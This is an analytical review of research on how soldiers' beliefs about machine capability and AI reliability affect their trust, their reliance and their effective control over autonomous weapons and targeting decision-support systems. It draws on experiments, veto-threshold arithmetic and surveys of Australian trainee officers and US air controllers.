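# Soldiers' beliefs about machine capability and human control over autonomous weapons

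## Human control of weapons and what the operator believes about the machine

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. Many proposals for regulating such weapons would have a person either approve each attack or watch the weapon and step in when needed. When that person relies on the machine and when they stop it depends on what they believe it can do. Soldiers get these beliefs, some of them wrong, from training, films, the news and the software on their phones.

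In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) gave trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy roughly the following briefing. A gunner sits in a shelter 500 metres from a checkpoint and operates a gun by remote control, using a camera and a screen. Colleagues are scouting the area on foot. Civilians there also carry weapons, so the gunner may fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. The trainees then watched video clips of a man coming out of a cabin with either a rifle or a camera in his hands. The software's label beside him on the screen, such as "rifle", was right, wrong or missing.

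In those clips the gun fired only when the participant clicked. A gun could instead fire at anyone the software labels as armed unless the gunner presses a veto button in time. Gunners with the same button and the same authority to use it would then act differently depending on what they believe about the software. A gunner who thinks the labels are almost never wrong won't press the button, and eventually the gun will kill a man holding a camera. One who thinks the software is a gimmick will press it every time, even when the man has a rifle and is about to fire on the patrol. One who has seen the test results, and knows that the software mislabels long lenses as rifles in poor light, will look again in just those cases.

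(Looking again is no guarantee either. Many of the Australian trainees shot the man with the long-lens camera, and the researchers' tentative explanation, in the Australian Army Research Centre's *Promotion of OP 40*, is that they took it for a rifle themselves. A gunner needs a fair idea of how good his own eyes are as well as of how good the software is.)

### Weapons that select targets and software that advises

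Countries already develop and use weapons that choose and attack targets (The Express Tribune, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026), but they have not agreed on a treaty to govern these weapons. According to Stanciuc's *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (2026), UN talks among 128 countries ended in November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate one, and will continue until 2028.

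Unlike an autonomous weapon, a decision-support system only identifies, ranks or recommends, and a person accepts or rejects its output. The labels on the gunner's screen are decision support as long as the gunner pulls the trigger. If the same labels are connected to the gun, as in the veto example, they become part of an autonomous weapon, even though the recognition software is unchanged.

Armies use decision support on a large scale. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the Maven Smart System, American software that combines data from many sources and uses computer vision to help find targets. Twenty people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to perform about as well as a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand support staff during Operation Iraqi Freedom. US Central Command reportedly used the same system extensively in the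 2026 war against Iran.

Most experiments on soldiers and military AI study decision support, partly because it is widely used and partly because responses to advice are easy to score. A researcher who made the picture knows whether a man in it holds a rifle, can show the participant a right or a wrong label, and can record what the participant does next. In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), for instance, 2,015 Israeli military personnel took part in two experiments with a close replica of a real targeting aid, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Researchers have no equally clear moment to score when an operator uses an autonomous weapon. The operator makes the main decisions before launch (where to send it, against what, for how long), and afterwards should usually do nothing. To study that, a researcher would need long periods of uneventful supervision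 interrupted by a rare failure, and preferably a real weapon.

Results about machine advice apply only partly to autonomous weapons. A recommendation prompts the operator to think before firing, but someone supervising an autonomous weapon may have to notice, without a prompt, that it has selected the wrong target before it fires.

### Formal and effective control

The usual terms describe a person's place in a "loop" that runs from finding a target to attacking it. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each engagement, as when the gun fires only after the gunner clicks. With a human on the loop, the weapon proceeds by itself while a person supervises and can intervene, as with the veto button. With the human out of the loop, the weapon attacks without anyone's approval or supervision, as when a drone hunts for vehicles after losing contact with its crew.

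These terms describe only the person's position. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, set out further requirements for the person, who must be able to follow the system's workings as they happen, be able to intervene if it fails, and be answerable for the result. A person has formal control when the rules and the equipment allow them to intervene, and effective control when they can also intervene well enough to change what happens in the cases that call for it. "Meaningful human control", a standard widely used in arms-control debate, requires effective control.

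One way to tell formal control from effective control is to ask what would happen if the machine were wrong. If the gun would still fire at the man with the camera, the gunner's control over that shot was only formal. This test isn't enough by itself, because a gunner who vetoes every shot regardless of what is on the screen would pass it, while also blocking the shots that protect the patrol. Control is effective only if the gunner intervenes often when the machine errs and rarely when it does not.

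Accurate beliefs about the machine help an operator control it, but they are not enough. A gunner who knows every weakness of the software but has only half a second to act has only formal control. The same is true of a gunner whose screen shows the software's label but not the image it is based on.

### Beliefs, trust and two ways of going wrong

A mental model is a person's idea of what a machine does, how it does it and when it fails. The gunner who knows how long lenses and poor light affect the labelling software has a fairly good mental model of it. A folk belief about machines comes from culture, hearsay or everyday technology rather than from training on the system or its test results. A soldier who has watched a chatbot invent a court case and concludes that the gun's labels must be unreliable too holds a folk belief.

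Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suspected that press reports about the errors of ChatGPT and Grok may have primed their participants to mistrust any AI, but they did not test this. Jungherr and colleagues have firmer evidence that general beliefs about AI affect views of military AI, though their evidence is about civilians. In their survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, the belief that AI in general is beneficial predicted support for military AI better than views on the use of force did. However, they measured support, and a person can support a weapon without having any view on how often it errs.

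Folk beliefs can be true. A gunner who distrusts the software's labels because of what they think of chatbots may happen to be right. But that belief isn't based on this software, so it doesn't help the gunner decide which labels to doubt.

Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a system will perform as needed. In *Trust in automation*, a review that much of the later research builds on, Lee and See add that the word applies only where the person faces uncertainty and has something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, acting on what the system does or indicates. A patrol leader who expects the gun's software to spot an ambush trusts it, and he relies on it when he sends his people across open ground because the screen shows no threat.

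Calibration is the match between a person's trust in a system and the system's reliability in the current conditions. Suppose the software's labels are right 95% of the time at noon and 60% of the time at dusk. A gunner who expects 95% at noon is well calibrated. If he expects the same at dusk, he shows overtrust, which is more trust than the system's reliability warrants. If errors at dusk lead him to expect only 60% at noon, he shows undertrust, which is less trust than its reliability warrants. Lee and See use "resolution" for how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. This gunner's trust has almost no resolution because he holds the same opinion of the software at noon and at dusk. Even if that opinion matched the software's average reliability, it would be too low at noon and too high at dusk.

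Researchers often describe operators' errors as automation bias or algorithm aversion. Automation bias is over-reliance on a machine. It can lead to an error of commission, in which the person follows wrong advice, as when the gunner fires at the man with the camera because the label reads "rifle". It can also lead to an error of omission, in which the person misses something the machine fails to flag, as when an armed man walks up to the patrol, no label appears, and the gunner does nothing. Algorithm aversion is the rejection of a machine's advice even when it is as good as or better than the alternative. For example, a gunner might ignore labels that are more accurate than his own eyesight at dusk, and hold his fire while a correctly labelled rifleman takes aim.

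Experiments capture some of these errors better than others. Kahn and colleagues asked cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, to identify aircraft, then gave them advice and let them change their answers. They counted following wrong advice from the AI as automation bias and rejecting correct advice as algorithm aversion. The experiment could not measure errors of omission, because cadets could revise an answer only after receiving a recommendation. This limitation matters for autonomous weapons, where a supervisor's typical failure would be to miss something. The researchers also point out that a cadet who kept a wrong answer may simply have felt sure of it. Their count of algorithm aversion therefore probably includes cadets who had nothing against the algorithm.

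### Why trust and reliance need separate measurements

People's trust in a machine does not closely predict how much they rely on it, so a questionnaire, though far cheaper, cannot fully replace an experiment. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed the research and found that the correlation between the two across people was on average quite low. In experiments that deliberately varied the machine's reliability, higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised actual dependence.

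In Lee and See's account, beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour only if circumstances allow. They give the example of an operator who trusts the automation and means to use it but has no time to switch it on. Circumstances can also lead people to use a system they distrust. Students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) called AI terrible at mathematics but used it anyway, because at two in the morning they had nobody else to ask. A sentry with one sensor and no other source to check it against is in much the same position.

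Soldiers, unlike students, also work under orders. An analyst may think poorly of a targeting program and still pass on its recommendations because the unit's procedures require it. Kahn and colleagues distinguish this from automation bias. In their view, if standing procedures require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the senior officers who wrote them. Retraining the analyst would not fix the problem. Conversely, an officer may say in a survey that AI will make the army stronger, yet check every recommendation against a map and follow the map when the two disagree.

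How often people follow the machine also does not show whether they control it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, define appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. A gunner who obeys every label from a system that is right 19 times in 20 will be right just as often, but he will catch none of its errors, including those that lead him to kill the wrong person. Researchers therefore have to look separately at the cases where the machine was wrong. Raees and Papangelis found only 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance with objective metrics, and 20 of those used novices, mostly on tasks from education, business and leisure.

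### What each kind of evidence can measure

Surveys measure stated attitudes. They can reach hundreds or thousands of soldiers and ask about weapons that do not exist yet. A survey experiment, which randomly varies the description of the weapon, can also show which feature changes the answers. But surveys do not measure behavior. Many of the Australian trainees reported that they stopped trusting the labels after the first mistake, but only the record of their shots could show whether they behaved differently.

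Tests measure behaviour, and the researcher knows the correct answer in every trial, so tests are the best source for how often people follow wrong advice or reject good advice. Their weakness is that little is at stake. The West Point cadets received bonus points worth 0.1 per cent of the course for completing the survey, and their mistakes put no aircraft at risk. Trials with real equipment come closer to service conditions, but usually involve fewer people. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) describes how some researchers also record brain activity or facial expressions, but a change in alertness or anxiety does not show what a soldier thinks the machine can do.

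Accident investigations and war reports describe how crews behave when they use weapons in the field, with the fear, fatigue and orders that a laboratory leaves out. They have no comparison group, and they over-represent cases where something went badly wrong, since nobody opens an inquiry when the machine labels an object correctly and the gunner believes it. Evidence of what a crew thought of the machine at the time usually comes from the crew's later account, given when they know the outcome and may have to answer for it.

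## Theory: how a belief about a machine changes what its operator does

Most theory about how people supervise machines comes from cockpits, ships' bridges and factory control rooms, not from weapons. Much of its vocabulary comes from Parasuraman and Riley, who in 1997 distinguished misuse (relying on automation too much) from disuse (neglecting it). They also defined abuse, in which designers and managers automate a task without regard for human performance and leave the operator whatever tasks remain. Adding a veto button to a gun is abuse in this sense if engineers do it because a rule requires human involvement, without checking whether a person can do the job.

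Misuse and disuse are behaviours, and a mistaken belief about the machine is only one of their causes. An operator may also misjudge his own skill or, as *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) points out, fail to realise that he can choose between the machine and a manual method. When a belief is the cause, it affects behaviour indirectly. For the gunner with the veto button, expectations of the labelling software affect how closely he watches it, and so whether he notices a wrong label. If he does notice one, he still has to press the button.

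Suppose he checks half of the labels, spots 80% of the wrong ones he checks, and presses the button for 75% of those he spots. He then stops 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 30%, of the software's errors. Spotting every wrong label he checked would raise this only to 37.5%, because he would still skip half the labels and not press the button for a quarter of the errors he saw.

### What operators expect

Soldiers have expectations of a system before they use it. Konaev and colleagues distinguish dispositional trust, which a person brings to any machine, from situational and learned trust. They cite a survey of 18,000 adults in which 70% of respondents in China said they trusted AI, compared with 25% in the United States. A new operator also usually knows what the machine is for, which can be enough to create trust. In an experiment that Lee and See describe, operators who had read a description of the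 automation's purpose began with a high level of trust in it. False alarms tend to make people slower to respond to warnings, but in another experiment, gossip that understated how often false alarms occurred counteracted this effect.

Lee and See divide the information that trust is based on into performance (what the machine does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). A soldier who lacks this information about a weapon may rely on a folk belief instead, and the resulting error depends on the belief.

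Software can be biased because it learns from examples that people chose. People who think machines are objective miss this because they assume that software must be impartial if it feels no fear, anger or prejudice. If most of the armed men in its training pictures wore long robes, the software may label men in robes as armed too often, and it will keep repeating that error. A gunner who believes the software is objective has no reason to look for such a pattern. He may also defer to it on whether a man with a rifle means to attack, although Mayer (2023), in *Trusting machine intelligence*, warns that image recognition does not interpret a situation as well as people do. The belief therefore predicts errors of commission that repeatedly affect the same kind of person.

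The belief that machines do not err concerns performance. It should also lead to errors of omission, since a gunner who holds it will take a missing label as proof that nobody is armed. A soldier can reasonably form this belief by watching a system do well in tests. Konaev and colleagues give the example of the Uber self-driving car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018. Its software had recognised pedestrians very accurately in simulations, but it was poor at handling unexpected behaviour such as jaywalking. An enemy can also cause errors on purpose. In one well-known demonstration, imperceptible changes to a picture made an algorithm mistake a turtle for a gun.

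A person who believes a machine is perfect can easily come to believe, after one error, that it is useless. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, started from the observation that operators both underuse automated aids and rely on them too much. Their later work, as Lee and See summarise it, explains this partly by suggesting that people who expect automation to perform perfectly may stop using it when they find it is imperfect. People in that research said they preferred automated aids to human ones, yet they were more likely to underuse the automated ones.

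A gunner can reach this belief by sound reasoning from a bad premise. The more reliable he thinks machines are in general, the more one mistake should make him doubt the one he is using. Suppose he thinks there is a 5% chance that his software is broken, and that broken software gets half its labels wrong. If he believes working software errs once in 1,000 labels, a single wrong label should make him 96% sure that his is broken. If he believes it errs once in 20, the same label should make him only about 34% sure.

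False alarms have a similar effect, and Parasuraman and Riley consider them a common cause of disuse. They often arise because whoever set the alarm did not consider how rare the danger is. Suppose software flags 99% of armed men and only 2% of unarmed ones, at a checkpoint where one man in 100 is armed. Among 10,000 men, it will flag 99 who are armed and 198 who are not. A gunner who finds that two flags in three are false may start ignoring the software. He would then lose useful information, because only one of the 9,703 men it did not flag is armed.

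Kraus et al. (2019), in *The more you know*, found that people's trust in an automated car fell after a malfunction and recovered as the car drove on without error. Telling people about the system's limits beforehand could prevent the fall. Lee and See report that people will rely on automation with a fault they know about, and that a small unpredictable fault damages trust more than a large constant one. For soldiers like the Australian trainees who lost trust after one wrong label, regaining it depends partly on using the software long enough to see it work.

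How trust changes may also depend on the person. Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, modelled the trust of 51 people who supervised simulated robots searching for survivors. They used different equations for good and bad performance, so that trust could fall faster than it rose, and fitted them to individuals as well as to groups. Suppose someone gains two points of trust from each success and loses ten from each failure. His trust will grow if the system succeeds 95% of the time but shrink if it succeeds 80% of the time, even though it is still usually right.

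The belief that a robot understands intent as a teammate does is a belief about purpose. A soldier told to "cover that road" knows without being told that he should not fire on an ambulance or on his own returning patrol. An autonomous weapon assigned to attack vehicles on the road may not make these exceptions. Lee and See point out that automation has only the purposes its designers gave it, but that people may still attribute motives to it, especially when it speaks. The predicted error is that the operator, before launch, leaves out a restriction that any comrade would have applied unprompted. Armed forces may encourage this belief. Konaev and colleagues describe the US military's wish for machines that are "trusted partners", and Mayer writes of AI as a member of the team. Some software may infer much of what an operator means, so the belief will be more accurate for some weapons than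 for others, and the operator has to know which kind he has.

A short course may not cure any of these beliefs, since a little knowledge of AI can raise over-reliance on it.

### Monitoring and the rare error

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring as a search for cues that something is wrong. The overseer has to receive the cues in time and be able to tell them apart from normal operation. His beliefs affect how hard he looks. Lee and See report that people may check highly trusted automation less often, so their trust keeps growing despite occasional faults. An operator who distrusts the machine doesn't use it, so he learns little about what it can do and has no reason to trust it more.

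Distrust of decision support is easier to overcome than distrust of an autonomous weapon. A gunner who ignores the labels on his screen can still see whether they are right. But Lee and See note that when automation carries out actions, an operator can observe how it performs only by relying on it. A commander who refuses to launch an autonomous weapon therefore learns nothing about it from his refusal.

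High reliability makes the remaining errors harder to catch, partly because the operator gets less practice at spotting them. If software gets one label in 20 wrong, the gunner sees its typical mistakes every day, but if it gets one in 2,000 wrong, the first mistake he sees may be the one that kills somebody. He will also turn his attention to other things. In experiments that Lee and See review, people who only had to monitor automation detected almost all its failures, while people who also had other tasks and used highly reliable automation detected fewer. Researchers found the same when they repeated the work with experienced pilots and with infrequent faults. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a later review, also found complacency where manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention, as they nearly always do for a soldier who has a radio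 to answer and a perimeter to watch.

Even an attentive and well-informed gunner will miss a larger share of a machine's errors when the machine is more accurate. Suppose his eyes are right nine times in ten, independently of the software, and he sees a man holding a camera that the software labels "rifle". If such labels are right 95% of the time, there is a 32% chance that this one is wrong. If they are right 99.5% of the time, the chance is only 4%, and he should normally believe the label over his own eyes. He will therefore miss the error on the rare occasion when the man really is holding a camera.

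More reliable software can leave fewer errors uncorrected even when the gunner catches a smaller share of them. In 1,000 labels, software that is 95% accurate makes 50 errors, and a gunner who catches 60% of them leaves 20. Software that is 99.5% accurate makes five, and a gunner who catches only 10% of them leaves four or five. The civilians at the checkpoint are safer with the better software, but the gunner adds almost nothing to their safety, and a rule that relies on him to catch its errors will not work.

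Lee and See also mention the view that an operator who rarely checks a reliable machine is sensibly weighing the effort of checking against the chance of a failure. A trusting temperament does not reliably predict that an operator will miss failures. In one study they cite, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for the others. Practice did help in a flight simulation, where people became substantially better at detecting the automation's failures after it returned an engine-monitoring task to them for ten minutes.

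### Overriding and blame

An operator who has noticed an error may still let it pass. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that overseers must know they are allowed to override, and that where managers measure throughput, overriding must not harm their careers. An analyst whose commander counts the targets approved each day may understand the software's faults and still approve a target he doubts.

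The machine can also provide an excuse. An officer who follows the software and kills the wrong person can say he did what the system advised, but if he overrides it and an attacker gets through, he can cite only his own judgment. Suppose he thinks a recommendation is 60% likely to be wrong, and expects twice as much blame for a mistaken veto as for a mistaken approval. His expected blame is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 if he approves and 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 if he vetoes, so to protect himself he approves a strike he believes is probably wrong. If his superiors think machines are objective, the excuse is stronger and he has more reason to defer.

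Blame can also discourage deference. An army that investigates every civilian death but never asks about missed targets gives its officers a reason to veto. People may also find it harder to share responsibility with a machine than with a colleague. Lee and See describe an experiment in which participants ran a semi-automatic pasteurisation plant and could hand over a pump either to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another operator. The same controller ran the pump in both cases. Trust had more to do with the decision to delegate when participants thought the helper was a machine, possibly because people feel they keep the final responsibility when they delegate to one. A targeting cell is very different from a pasteurisation plant, and a superior may have ordered the analyst to use the software, so the experiment is only weak evidence about soldiers.

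### What a veto is worth

Take 1,000 strike recommendations from a decision-support system, of which a share *a* is right. The operator vetoes a share *d* of the wrong ones and a share *f* of the right ones. An outcome is correct if a right strike goes ahead or a wrong one does not, so the share of correct outcomes is

*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*d*

The same sum applies to an autonomous weapon whose supervisor can veto its attacks. With *a* = 0.9, different operators get these results:

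| Operator | *d* | *f* | Wrongful strikes | Missed targets | Correct outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never vetoes | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 900 |
| Overtrusts | 0.1 | 0.01 | 90 | 9 | 901 |
| Undertrusts | 0.9 | 0.4 | 10 | 360 | 630 |
| Discriminates | 0.6 | 0.03 | 40 | 27 | 933 |

Without vetoes, the share of correct outcomes is *a*. Vetoes raise it only if (1 − *a*)*d* is larger than *af*, or equivalently if *d*/*f* is larger than *a*/(1 − *a*), which here is 9. The overtrusting operator has a ratio of 10, just above the threshold. The undertrusting operator catches nine errors in ten, but his ratio is only 2.25, so the army would get more correct outcomes without his vetoes.

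That conclusion assumes that a missed target is as bad as a wrongful strike, which few people would accept. If a wrongful strike counts *w* times as much, the threshold becomes *a*/(*w*(1 − *a*)). With *w* = 9 it falls to 1, so any operator who vetoes wrong recommendations more readily than right ones reduces total harm. If each missed target counts as one unit of harm and each wrongful strike as nine, the machine alone causes 900 units. The overtrusting operator reduces this to 819, the undertrusting one to 450 and the discriminating one to 387. With this weighting, undertrust looks much better than overtrust, although the operators behave as before.

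A more accurate machine makes the veto harder to justify. At *a* = 0.99, with both mistakes counting equally, the threshold is 99. Even the discriminating operator, whose ratio is 20, would reduce the correct outcomes from 990 to 966 out of 1,000. This supports an objection in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) that people often build these systems to get better decisions than human experts make. With *w* = 9, the threshold at that accuracy falls to 11, and the same operator is useful again. The case for giving him a veto over a very accurate machine therefore depends on how much worse it is to kill the wrong person than to miss a target.

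The operators in the table differ in skill as well as trust. One can isolate the effect of belief with a method from *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) and *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023), which use signal detection theory to model a person working with a classifier. The theory separates sensitivity, how well someone can tell two kinds of case apart, from the criterion, how much evidence they need before they respond. The best criterion depends on how bad each mistake is and how common each kind of case is. A person with a classifier should therefore use one criterion when it raises an alarm and another when it doesn't. Our gunner should require strong evidence both to reject a "rifle" label and to decide that an unlabelled man is armed.

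The operator should veto a recommendation when what he sees is at least *a*/(1 − *a*) times as likely if the recommendation is wrong as if it is right (again counting both mistakes equally). He doesn't know *a*, so he uses what he believes it to be. Three hypothetical operators have equally good eyesight, and to them right and wrong recommendations look on average two standard deviations apart. All three work with a system that is right 90% of the time.

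- One believes it is right 99% of the time. He stops about 10 of the 100 wrong strikes and almost none of the right ones, for 909 correct outcomes.
- One knows the true figure. He stops 46 wrong strikes and 16 right ones, for 930.
- One believes it is right half the time. He stops 84 wrong strikes and 143 right ones, for 841.

The same calculation shows how hard it is to infer a belief from behaviour. An operator who knows that the system is 90% accurate, but considers a wrongful strike nine times worse than a missed target, will veto the same recommendations as the operator who believes it is right half the time. An observer could not tell from their vetoes alone which operator is mistaken about the system's accuracy.

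### What the arithmetic leaves out

Time pressure has opposite effects depending on what happens when the operator does nothing. Suppose the discriminating operator runs out of time on 30% of recommendations. If he is on the loop, those strikes go ahead, his *d* falls to 0.42 and his *f* to 0.021, and correct outcomes drop from 933 to 923. If he is in the loop, those strikes do not go ahead. This prevents more wrongful strikes but blocks nearly a third of the right ones, and correct outcomes drop to 683. An army that loses targets this way will be tempted to move the human from in the loop to on the loop.

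The operator may also make the same errors as the machine. A long lens, for example, can look like a rifle to both. If he never catches half of the system's errors and catches 60% of the rest, his *d* is 0.3 and the gain from his vetoes shrinks from 33 correct outcomes to three. Tests can easily miss this overlap. A researcher who plants wrong labels at random will include many obvious ones, such as "rifle" beside a man with empty hands, and will measure a higher *d* than the operator will achieve against the software's real errors.

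The formula treats *a* as fixed, but a real system becomes less accurate at dusk or when the enemy changes tactics. If accuracy fell to 60%, the threshold would fall to 1.5, and the undertrusting operator who reduced the number of correct outcomes at 90% would increase it from 600 to 720. The formula also treats *d* and *f* as independent of *a*, although an operator who has seen 500 correct recommendations in a row will probably veto less than he did at the start.

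Real operators also seldom work with just one machine. Mayer describes layers of trust, in which a commander who uses planning software also depends on the autonomous units beneath it and on the AI that processes their sensor data. The commander may see only a recommendation, with no image to check. The count begins with recommendations an operator can veto, so it leaves out every armed man the software never flagged.

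## Attitude surveys of soldiers and cadets

Asking soldiers how reliable they believe a machine to be is the easiest way to find out. An early example is Moshkina and Arkin's *Lethality and Autonomous Systems*, a survey of soldiers, robotics researchers, policymakers and the public for the US Army Research Office. Most surveys since then have asked soldiers whether they would serve beside a machine, prefer it to another, or support its use, rather than how often they expect it to make mistakes.

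Nearly all the survey answers date from before 2025, so they reflect opinions about earlier machines. The largest survey of trainee officers took place more than three years before the release of ChatGPT, and the best-known American study is about the drones of 2014.

### Serving beside a robot

In early 2019, just over 800 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy answered a long questionnaire about robots in combat. In *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Galliott and Wyatt wrote that they believed it was the largest survey of serving military personnel on the subject at the time. Almost all the trainees were between 18 and 24, and about a quarter were women. Of the trainees, 45% were from the army, 33% from the air force and 22% from the navy.

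The main question was how willing they would be to deploy in a team "involving robots to achieve a combat mission". The robots were "potentially lethal" and came in four versions:

1. A human operator has to control every function.
2. Human operators control the robot, but it can perform some preprogrammed functions independently.
3. The robot uses preprogrammed "decision making" to determine how to employ force in predefined areas, without direct human oversight.
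4. The robot imitates human-level decision-making, creates and completes its own tasks in any environment without human input, and learns from its mistakes.

Only 3.3% of respondents were unwilling or somewhat unwilling to deploy with the level-one robot, and 6% with the level-two robot. At level three, 51.7% were still willing or somewhat willing, but only 15.8% of all respondents chose "willing" rather than "somewhat willing". At level four, 13.2% chose "willing".

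Galliott and Wyatt report that 42% of navy, 48% of army and 50% of air force respondents were unwilling or somewhat unwilling to deploy beside the level-four robot, which works out at about 47% of the whole sample. They and The Canberra Times both describe this as a majority, but "nearly half" would be safer.

It also matters which robot counts as an autonomous weapon. Galliott and Wyatt reserve the term for level four, but a level-three gun that fires by itself at anyone it identifies as armed inside a marked zone is also an autonomous weapon by the usual definition. A slim majority of the trainees would have served beside that gun. The level-four robot has human-level judgment, sets its own tasks, works anywhere and learns as it goes. No army had such a machine in 2019. The description adds all these features at once, so it is impossible to tell from the answers which of them put the trainees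 off.

A few trainees objected even to robots with little or no independence. Galliott and Wyatt point out that the Australian forces already used equipment with that little independence, such as remotely operated gun turrets, and they doubt that these trainees would refuse to join a unit that had it. They think the idea of a lethal robot was enough to make some people uneasy, whatever the robot could do.

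The survey then listed ten possible benefits of autonomous systems and thirteen risks, and asked trainees how important each was to their view. Between 83% and 89% rated reduced harm to Australian forces, to allies and to civilians as important, but fewer than 12% said the same of reduced harm to enemy combatants. Lower cost, which defence planners often cite as a reason to buy such systems, was important to 26.5%. Among the risks, trainees most often rated the accuracy of targeting and identification as important (over 86%), followed by safety (83%), loss of human control (75.5%) and accountability (59.4%).

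The Canberra Times wrongly reported the safety figure as "the main reason" that 80% of the trainees gave for being unwilling. The trainees had only rated the importance of items on a list, and one who would happily serve beside the level-four robot could also rate safety as important. The ratings don't show how likely the trainees thought failure was either, since a trainee could consider safety important without expecting a failure.

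Galliott and Wyatt suggest that more trainees worried about loss of control than about accountability because they feared that robots would "go rogue, so to speak". If so, some of them may have picked up a folk belief from films. However, "loss of human control" also covers a jammed radio link, which an officer could sensibly worry about.

In another article based on the survey, Galliott and Wyatt report that the trainees cared less about ease of use than about reliable, transparent decision-making and the ability to monitor the system properly. The survey asked about several aids to monitoring, including a description of what the robot plans to do, a confirmation that it has understood a command, and a measure of its confidence in its decisions. These aids would help an operator build an accurate mental model of the machine. The trainees' interest in monitoring suggests that they didn't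 expect to trust the robot without checking it.

In *Empirical Data on Attitudes Toward Autonomous Systems*, Galliott, Baggiarini and Rupka list perceived capabilities among their themes, along with whether trainees would rather oversee a robot or carry out a mission themselves. They conclude that the trainees were open to working with such systems under the right conditions. The survey question about deployment, however, specified what the robots could do. It described the level-four robot as having human-level judgment, so trainees who accepted the description were assessing a hypothetical machine, while those who thought such a machine impossible may have answered with a cruder one in mind.

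In *A consideration of how emerging military leaders perceive themes*, Galliott and Wyatt (2021) quote in full another question, about who should be held responsible for an error by a level-three robot working within the manufacturer's instructions. Because the error is given in the question, the answers concern blame and don't measure how often the trainees expected errors.

### Aircraft with and without a pilot on board

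Few of the trainees can have used the machines they were asked about, but the people in the best-known American study might have to call on armed drones in their jobs. Macdonald and Schneider (2018), in *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare*, describe a survey of about 450 joint terminal attack controllers and joint fires observers, which ran from 2014 to early 2015. Controllers direct aircraft that attack close to friendly troops, and observers help to locate the targets. Respondents said whether they would rather have a crewed aircraft or an armed drone in various situations.

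A remote crew flew each of these drones and decided when to fire, so they were neither autonomous weapons nor decision-support systems. The study is still relevant because it shows how troops judge a weapon with nobody on board, and Macdonald and Schneider thought the results had implications for human-machine teams in general.

*Fuzzy Thinking about Drones* (Askonas and Howard, 2018) reports that 63% of the controllers and observers preferred a crewed aircraft in situations of high risk to both the aircrew and the troops on the ground. *Trust, Troops, and Reapers* (Anderson, Blair and colleagues, 2018) quotes a figure of almost 90% for situations in which the enemy was close and the risk of friendly fire was high. In interviews, controllers said they would take one crewed A-10, an attack aircraft that ground troops are fond of, over ten remotely piloted ones. This answer is striking because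 the aircraft is the same in both cases. However, no remotely piloted A-10 existed, and Askonas and Howard compare the question to asking a cavalryman in 1913 whether he would like one horse or ten horseless carriages.

Macdonald and Schneider distinguish confidence, the belief that a drone can complete a mission, from trust, the willingness to use one. Only confidence is a belief about capability, since trust is closer to an intention to rely on the drone. They could not find how much confidence is needed to create trust. They say they did not try to establish whether respondents' perceptions were accurate, so the study cannot show whether respondents undertrusted drones or had good reason to be wary of them.

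Macdonald and Schneider's critics, Howard and Askonas, thought the controllers trusted drones too little because they lacked experience with them. Howard had directed both drones and crewed aircraft as a controller in Iraq, and he and Askonas argue that most controllers had seldom worked with armed drones. The respondents did have much less experience with drones, which accounted on average for only 20% of the aircraft they had controlled. But the survey does not establish whether experience builds trust. Respondents with more drone experience were only slightly more favourable to drones, and if experience made no difference, a gap at least that large would still occur by chance about three times in ten. Those who had more contact with drone crews were about twice as likely to prefer drones. Macdonald and Schneider call this difference almost significant, but if contact made no difference,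 one at least as large would still occur by chance about one time in nine.

Askonas and Howard also argue that the fear of friendly fire was misplaced. They found one documented case of a drone hitting US troops in Iraq and Afghanistan, against dozens for crewed aircraft. They admit that the comparison is inexact because there were more crewed aircraft. Anderson and colleagues put drones' share of strikes in the American air campaign of 2015 at about 7%. If that share held throughout both wars and each strike was equally likely to hit friendly troops, there would be about 13 crewed incidents for each drone incident. "Dozens" is more than 13, so drones may have been safer, but one incident is too few to be sure.

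Anderson and colleagues, who included senior drone pilots, also objected that respondents had recruited other respondents, so the sample may have consisted largely of groups of friends. They added that observers are not certified to direct air strikes, and that roughly half of the Marine Corps' controllers are themselves aircrew from crewed aircraft, and so not the neutral judges Macdonald and Schneider had wanted.

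Their main argument is that controllers used drones all the time, which shows trust if trust means willingness to use a weapon. One drone wing averaged 1,576 strikes a year in 2014 and 2015. In the battle for Sirte in Libya, over 70% of Reaper drone strikes were "danger close", near enough to friendly troops to put them at serious risk, and some were within 25 metres.

That argument works against Macdonald and Schneider's definition of trust, but not against their finding. The Sirte figure shows what Reapers were doing there, but not how often controllers who could have had either aircraft picked the Reaper. A controller who would rather have a fighter may still take the Reaper that is already overhead. Anderson and colleagues answer that crewed aircraft were often available too, and that the Reaper's small missile suits targets close to friendly troops or civilians, where a fighter's bombs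 would kill over too wide an area. On their account, controllers chose whichever aircraft suited the job.

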